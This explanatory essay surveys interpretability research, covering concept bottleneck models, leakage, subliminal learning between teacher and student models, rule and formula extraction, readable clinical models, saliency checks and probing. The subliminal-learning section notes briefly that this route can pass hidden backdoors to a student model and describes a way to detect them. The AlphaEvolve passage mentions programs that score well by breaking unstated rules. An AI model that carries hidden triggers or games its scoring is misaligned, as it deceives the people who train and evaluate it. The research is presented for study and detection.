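Suppose f is 2 × narrowing + 1 × spurs, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The model gives an X-ray 0.9 for narrowing and 0.8 for spurs, so the answer is 2.6. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set the spurs score to 0, which lowers the answer to 1.8. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Because it changes the model's score and not the patient's knee, it shows how the model uses a concept, not what causes arthritis.

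Training requires people to label the concepts as well as the answers. The team used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise:

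error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. On X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.42 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. On birds, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network, and it got only about 3% of the individual attributes wrong.

Replacing just two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the researchers replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, probably because its second part had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ as low as 0.01, correcting the concepts made the answers slightly worse. The researchers took the corrections from recorded values, with no radiologist involved, so the results show what perfect corrections could achieve.

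### Information that leaks through the scores

Even when an answer depends only on concept scores, the concepts may not fully explain it, because the scores can carry other information about the input. Researchers call this leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for it by training X-ray models with a single concept each. One concept reveals fairly little about arthritis. Predictions from its true value had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, and independently trained models did about as badly. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept scores must have carried other information about the X-ray.

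Joint training rewards the first part of the network for passing on extra information, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the first part on the concepts alone, then trained the second part to classify each digit as odd or even. Without leakage, the second part would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

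The exact scores carried the extra information. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a model might give the 9 a score of 0.10 for being a 4 and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the digits apart. Extra information in a score could also mislead a doctor. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a model's score for "increased tremor" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremor itself may not.

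One fix for leakage is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that leakage is then impossible by definition. This claim seems too strong, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the data. Ten such answers can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups.

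*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the fault to the training objective, which rewards scores that contain everything about their concept but doesn't penalise them for containing anything else. The paper's method adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between each score and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every X-ray with a bone spur should then get nearly the same score for that concept, so the score can carry little other information.

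*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes another design and checks it with two tests. Accuracy should fall to chance when the researchers shuffle the concepts, and should not fall at all when they supply the true concept values. The new design passed both tests, but an older one that uses graded scores leaked a lot of information beyond the concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that a model without leakage can perform only as well as its list of concepts allows, and real lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model designed not to leak identified 48% of species correctly, while a model with 500 extra, unnamed activations identified 73%. Models with unnamed activations often ignore corrections, but this one responded well to them because its training also penalised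 wrong answers it gave when all the named concepts were set to their true values. For each species, the five activations it weighted most heavily were mostly the same as the other model's top five concepts.

This is a good argument for tolerating leakage when accuracy matters most, and it shows that corrections can work despite leakage. But the extra information is still unreadable, so a person who inspects the 22 scores sees only part of the basis for the answer, as Espinosa Zarlenga accepts, and can't use them to verify the rest.

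### When real people make the corrections

People are less reliable than recorded values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models to 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosing skin conditions and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Participants' decisions moved closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Five of the clinicians never changed a concept.

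Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on eight of the ten cases each person saw.

| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
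| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help are too small to be statistically reliable. But people were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of those and only 5% of the ones it had got right. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, though these people may have been more motivated. Corrections did not help on emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation than a striped chest. A shared concept seems to help most when the person and the model can both easily tell whether it is present.

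### How one model teaches another

Machines can pass knowledge to each other without an agreed list of concepts. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Where a person would label a photograph "cat", the teacher can supply a soft label, which gives a probability for every possible answer, such as 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for fox and 0.01 for lorry. The student learns from a single photograph that this cat looks somewhat like a fox and hardly like a lorry. The small decimals that caused leakage in the digit experiment are useful here because the aim is to pass on as much as possible.

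They can also carry things that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even without soft labels, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the procedure. Researchers first give the teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and collect its responses to unrelated requests. They then train a student on those responses and ask it about the trait. In the best-known version, the teacher only continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and a filter discards any response that contains anything else. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

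Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced the effect in two openly available models and explained much of how it works. They computed the difference between the teacher's average activations with and without the instruction. This difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The student acquired almost none of the trait when they removed the vector while the teacher was writing numbers, but acquired it when they gave the teacher the vector in place of the instruction. Training had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

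The vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts as a copy of that model can reproduce those numbers by shifting its activations in the same way, which also affects its answers about animals. A different model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't produce the same shift. This explains why subliminal learning works mainly between copies of one model.

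The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small addition to them. When they trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect depends on LoRA there too.

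### Checking by reading the training material

Someone who reads the lists of numbers can verify that they don't mention cats, but this doesn't show what a student will learn from them. Avoiding text written by a model isn't enough either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a variant in which researchers use the teacher only to select examples from an existing collection of people's preferences. A reader could approve every example and still miss the pattern in the selection.

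Developers therefore have reason to record which model wrote or selected the material, and whether the student is a copy of it. They can also test the student's behaviour, but the results depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and included a standard opening instruction in the student's training. The trained student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 13% without it, which is close to the 9% before training. A tester who left out the instruction could easily have concluded that nothing had been passed on.

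Behavioural tests also require some idea of what to look for, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the same route can transmit backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The paper's method compares the changes in the student's parameters with directions that represent words in the original model, and identifies the trait from the words that match best. It does not require the training material or a guess at the right question, but it can identify only traits for which there is a word to compare.

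## Can a trained model be rewritten as rules or equations?

People could read an expert system because people had written its rules. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to make trained networks readable too, by looking for a short set of rules that gives the same answers as the network. They call this rule extraction.

It is easy for the little mail filter. Suppose the filter moves a message to the junk folder whenever its score is above 0. A link always outweighs a known sender, so a single rule reproduces every decision:

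if the message contains a link, then it is junk

The rule loses the difference between probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88, but the filter's owner can read and dispute it. Nobody could derive such a rule by hand for a large network.

### Taking the network apart or querying it

Some methods treat each intermediate activation in a network as an on/off switch, find the combinations of inputs that turn it on, and join these into rules for the whole network. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, object that activations may not behave like switches and that these methods usually produce too many rules to understand. Each rule can join conditions only with "and", so a switch that turns on when any five of ten conditions hold needs 252 rules.

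Other methods ignore the network's parameters. Researchers run the network on as many cases as they like and fit a readable model to its outputs. This works for any kind of model, including one whose owner keeps the parameters secret. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, fits a decision tree, a series of questions where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

TREPAN first runs the network on all the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs. The tree will therefore describe the network, mistakes included. It begins as a single leaf that gives every case the same verdict, and TREPAN then replaces leaves with questions, one at a time. To decide which leaf comes next, it calculates:

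priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf. Fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 0.9 has a priority of 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% with a fidelity of 0.5 has a priority of 0.05, so it gets a question first.

Ordinary tree-building programs run short of examples deeper in the tree, because each question divides the training data into smaller groups. TREPAN generates more examples as needed. If only patients over 60 with chest pain reach a leaf, it generates random patients who meet both conditions and runs the network on them, until it has at least 1,000 cases. It draws each feature separately, so some generated patients combine values that no real patient would have.

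TREPAN then finds the single question that best separates the cases by the network's output. It adds conditions to that question one at a time, checking whether a question like "does the patient have at least two of these three symptoms?" separates the cases better. One question of this form can replace all 252 rules in the example above. TREPAN stops adding questions at a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the cases there. The experiments also limited each tree to 15 questions.

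| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree (C4.5) | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and the directly trained one had 155. The networks had evidently learned something from the data that direct training missed, and the extracted trees retained some of it, though every one was less accurate than its network.

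### What 94% fidelity means

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an extracted tree agrees with it on 940. On the other 60 cases, one of them must be right and the other wrong. If the network is right on x of those 60, then:

cases the tree gets right = (900 − x) + (60 − x) = 960 − 2x

x can range from 0 to 60, so the tree's accuracy can range from 84% to 96%. The same calculation for heart disease, treated as a yes-or-no diagnosis, gives a range from 78.6% to 90.4%. The tree was actually 81.8% accurate, so the network was right in nearly three quarters of the cases where the two disagreed.

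High fidelity doesn't show that the tree calculates its outputs the way the network does, either. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again (Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the software depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a rule about race could match the scores quite well even if the software used only age and criminal record.

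TREPAN's invented patients give some protection against this mistake. The program draws each feature separately, which breaks the correlations between features. A feature that the network ignores then no longer helps predict the network's output. However, researchers usually measure fidelity on real cases, where the correlations remain.

### From rules to formulas

Scientists often want an equation instead of a tree. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A program assembles formulas from variables, constants and operations such as + and ×, tests how well each one fits, and alters the better ones to make new candidates. It can't try every formula, since even ten symbols make ten billion strings of length ten.

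A longer formula can nearly always fit more closely, if only by matching the noise, so the program has to weigh error against length. One widely used program, PySR, lists its best formulas in order of length and compares each with the one before:

score = fall in error ÷ increase in length

Suppose the best formula of length 5 has an error of 0.40, the best of length 9 has 0.02, and the best of length 13 has 0.019. The second formula scores 0.38/4, or 0.095, and the third scores 0.001/4, or 0.00025, so PySR would favour the second.

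Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used PySR to extract a law from a network. They trained the network on 30 years of the movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, to predict how each would accelerate. One part of the network took a pair of bodies and computed something that played the role of a force between them. Each body also had one adjustable number that played the role of its mass. The team then ran PySR on 500 outputs from the force part alone, because searching for a formula in the raw orbits would have taken far longer. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the highest score was Newton's law of gravitation:

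force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant, which PySR also estimated accurately.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted within months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula did better because it differed from the network where the network was wrong, like a tree that gets 960 cases right in the example above. Those differences would have lowered its fidelity score.

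Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied much of the physics themselves. They built the network to divide force by mass to get acceleration and to make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which are Newton's second and third laws. But the general approach can also find formulas that nobody knew. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier version, applied to a simulation of dark matter, produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

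A network without this built-in structure can predict orbits well and still contain no such law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on orbits. They then trained it a little further to predict forces and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Each sample of data gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. Symbolic regression did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true state of each system, so the search method doesn't explain the failure. Too little data doesn't seem to explain it either, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with a training set of 20 billion tokens, the small units in which transformers process data.

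### Discovering a law or remembering it

Language models can also propose formulas, but they have trained on textbooks that contain known ones. A model that receives planetary data and writes down Newton's law may be recalling it. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports a system that exactly recovered 31 of 120 well-known physics equations, and treats this as a sign of recall. To make recall less likely, the researchers replaced variable names in other test problems with labels such as x₀ and x₁.

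*LLM-SRBench* (2025) went further and disguised the laws themselves. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), it solved some known equations for a different variable and added invented terms to others. The best system at the time found 31.5% of the formulas.

A more recent test separates memory from discovery more cleanly. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research. They first asked 14 models to write the published formula for each problem from a description of the variables, without any data. All 14 models succeeded on 11 problems, and none succeeded on 46. The researchers then altered the published formulas, for example by adding a plausible new term, and built simulators that followed the altered laws with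 realistic noise. The models had to choose their own experiments and work out the altered laws.

On the 11 familiar problems, the models recovered at least the published part of the formula 92% of the time, compared with 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the complete new law only 12% to 13% of the time in both groups, so memory helped only with the part that was already known. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, never found a complete law, while GPT-6 found 42% of them, and 39% on the problems where no model had recalled the formula, which is clear evidence of discovery. These scores probably understate what the best models can do, since they ran at medium effort for at most 30 steps.

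The same study shows that a formula can fit data well and still be scientifically invalid. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of models whose formulas fitted the same real data unequally well. The better-fitting formula was the more scientifically valid one in only 53.6% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

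### Searching for programs

Some knowledge is easier to write as a procedure than as a formula. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for computer programs by combining language models with automatic scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the search starts from a few simple programs. In each round, a language model writes altered versions of the better programs, the system runs and scores them, and the next round starts from the highest scorers.

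The language model writes new code. This is not extraction, because nobody translates the model's parameters into rules or equations. A good score is evidence that the code works, whether or not the model can explain why. The code is readable from the outset, but understanding it may still take work. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how experts review AlphaEvolve's programs, check the numbers and reconstruct missing arguments.

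People also have to write the scoring function, which AlphaEvolve can't change. One problem in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around another sphere of the same size. Even with goals this clear, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. A program that scores well by breaking an unstated rule is another case of Goodhart's law.

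Some programs can't be tested by running them. In Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush's *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (2026), teams of AI agents look for better programs for quantum computers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), reports that the agents made one basic routine 290 times faster. Some of the programs are too large to test on any existing machine, so the agents had to prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of the proof.

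### Building a readable model from the start

Rudin thinks that for decisions about bail or medical treatment, people should train models they can read instead of extracting rules from opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, she argues, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell which explanations to trust.

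The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

This is the same trade-off as in symbolic regression. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS produced this list:

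1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also invite typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems. Rudin suspects that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it.

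*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a stronger argument, drawn from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

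The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they survived more often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send patients with asthma home would have put them in great danger. A held-out test would not have revealed this danger, just as it did not reveal the watermark on the horse pictures.

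The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers could have corrected them for asthma, but not for similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because of extra care. The project therefore chose logistic regression, the type of model the mail filter uses, where fixing the problem meant changing one number.

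Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. The model also included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of such comparisons. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so in 85%, and logistic regression did so in 84%.

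The asthma pattern appeared again, in a form doctors could see and remove. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The heart-rate curve revealed that the records listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

Doctors could catch the asthma problem by reading the model because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If a readable model showed an unfamiliar pattern, they couldn't tell from the curve alone whether it was a discovery or another effect of treatment.

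### Replies to Rudin

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's calculation. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on them. The paper cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. But it also cites studies in which explanations made people rely too much on software or made them less accurate.

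*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to the idealisations in scientific models, and adds that a readable model is also a simplification, of the world rather than of another model. This is true, but the two simplifications have different consequences. When a readable model is wrong about the world, its decisions are wrong too, and people can discover this by checking outcomes. Checking outcomes won't expose a wrong explanation of an opaque model, because the model can perform well even when the explanation is wrong.

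The evidence is mixed on whether readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) finds that a descendant of Caruana's model is competitive with random forests and another popular opaque method on several standard datasets. But in *TabPFN-3* (2026), an opaque transformer beats every other method compared on a benchmark of 51 datasets, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that people understand very little about how models of this family compute their predictions. Part of the transformer's lead is measured in Elo points, which reflect how often one method beats another but not by how much, so the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model could still be small. As a compromise, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque model to choose which pairs of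 features a readable one should include.

### When many models fit equally well

The idea that accuracy and simplicity conflict owes much to the statistician Leo Breiman. In Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), random forests misidentified 3.4% of letters, while single trees misidentified 12.4%. The difference was small for predicting diabetes, where the error rates were 24.2% for random forests and 25.3% for single trees.

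Breiman also described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. He named it after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many may predict an outcome almost equally well. Breiman gave three five-variable equations whose errors were within 1% of each other, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting values, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

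In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this effect to argue against Breiman's claim about simplicity. If a great many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. She expects this where outcomes are noisy, as in medicine or criminal justice, because noise prevents even the most complex model from predicting much better than a simple one. Breiman's diabetes result fits this. Identifying a letter involves little noise, and Rudin concedes that very complex networks dominate work on images and language.

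The same effect makes it harder to trust what a readable model seems to show about the world. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree of court delays. The tree singled out one district, and he overheard a judge say that the people there had always dragged their feet. But Breiman found that removing 2% or 3% of the data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same accuracy, and such a tree might not have singled out that district. Rudin accepts this difficulty and recommends investigating causes with methods that don't depend on any single model. For images and language, where a short and accurate substitute may not exist, researchers have tried to read the network's activations instead.

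## Can knowledge be read from a network's internal activity?

An image network processes each photograph by computing a long series of activations, and it derives its answer from the last of them. A person reading these activations would see only numbers. In the field of interpretability, researchers have developed methods that turn these calculations into something people can recognise, such as a picture, a familiar concept or a short algorithm. The results are often persuasive, and some of the most useful studies have tested whether they accurately describe the network.

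### Pictures that look like explanations

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the mail filter, the gradient of the score is 2 for a link and −1 for a known sender. These are the filter's parameters, so replacing them with random numbers would change the map.

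Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each layer. Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. But maps from a popular method called Guided BackProp stayed the same even when every parameter was random. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so these maps can't have been showing what the trained network had learned.

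The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit. Some methods seem mainly to trace outlines. An edge detector, a simple program with no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map can easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

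Other methods gave mixed results. With one called Integrated Gradients, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomising, but the map soon differed from the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Later methods have done better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps made by masking parts of the image change as more layers become random. This is only a minimal requirement, since a map can depend on a network's parameters and still misrepresent them.

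### Scores that add up

Similar methods give each feature in a table of data, such as an applicant's income, a score for its contribution to the output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, which means that:

sum of the scores = output for this case − average output for a baseline

The baseline might be the training data or a case with every feature set to 0. This looks like fair accounting, but it doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose that a model has one feature, x, and that x is 1 in this case and 0 in the baseline. Here are two possible models:

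f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g output 0 for the baseline and 1 for this case, so the feature must get a score of 1 in both. Yet raising x to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 and lowers the output of g to 0.88. A loan applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase x would hurt their application if the model were g.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that they treat features separately whenever the model does. If the model could be any moderately complex neural network, a person who sees only the scores can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether increasing a feature will raise or lower the output. A score of 0 also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, though the paper quotes a study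 of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero scores that way.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to simple models such as the mail filter, and plain gradients remain reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend altering the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary. In the example above, running the model once at x = 1.1 would have given the answer.

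The difficulty remains if we rank the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the Rashomon effect, where equally good models can rely on two features in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be unfaithful to one of them.

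### Looking for chess concepts

Probes examine the activations directly. A probe is a small model that people train to predict a concept from the activations in one layer of a network, without altering the network. The concept might be whether a chess player still has both bishops, which is 1 or 0 for any position. The probe computes:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is an activation, and training determines b and the w's. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe then applies the same curve as the mail filter to the sum. If its predictions are accurate on held-out positions, people can read the concept from that layer with a simple sum. The w's form a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for the concept. The prediction rises when the activations move in that direction.

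In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts in a network trained without human games. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety, and added 116 of their own. They computed each concept's value for positions from 100,000 human games, then trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers and at many stages of its training.

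Many concepts were readable with high but imperfect accuracy. They typically became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy usually rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. Most of what the later layers compute remains unexplained.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because the probe might compute the concept instead of reading it from the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board position and on the network before training. These mostly did much worse, and probes for random labels scored zero. AlphaZero's training had evidently made the concepts easier to read, though it could not have added information, since the board already determines the value of every concept. In a longer version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains the same information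 as the original but is much harder for people to understand.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, the version from step 32,000 valued them soundly, and later versions mainly improved at king safety and attack. The numerical analysis showed a similar order, with piece values first and king safety later.

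### Present but not used

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Suppose one layer computes an activation that is 1 if a message arrived at night, and the next layer multiplies it by 0. A probe could use the activation to identify night messages perfectly, even though the activation has no effect on the output.

AlphaZero is a likely example. McGrath and colleagues trained a small model to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the values of human concepts. One concept was imbalance, Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance had almost no weight in the small model's predictions. This evidence is indirect, because the paper's methods find correlations, not causes.

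Researchers have to change a network's internal activity to find out whether the network uses what they have found there. In ablation, they remove an activation or a direction, for instance by setting it to 0. If the network can then no longer do something, it needed what they removed. In steering, they add a concept vector to the activations. If the output changes as expected, the vector is enough to cause that behaviour in those conditions. Blank and colleagues used both methods on the teacher model with a preference for cats.

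### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) combined these methods to recover a whole algorithm. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

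The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a real clock, each hour is 30°, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The total wraps round by itself, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. With 113 numbers, each step is 360°/113, or a whole multiple of that. If w is the size of the step, the number a has the angle wa. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the point's horizontal and vertical positions, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

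cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the 12-hour clock, 10 has the angle 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 5 has the angle 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

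cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. But 4 o'clock still scores 0.87, and on a circle of 113 numbers the neighbours would score almost the same as the right answer. The network avoids this by using five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and adding up their scores. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would get 5, and an answer off by one would get about −2.

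A formula built from these five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing any one of the five from the output made the network's errors much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced the errors by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 activations in the middle of the network with formulas left its accuracy unchanged.

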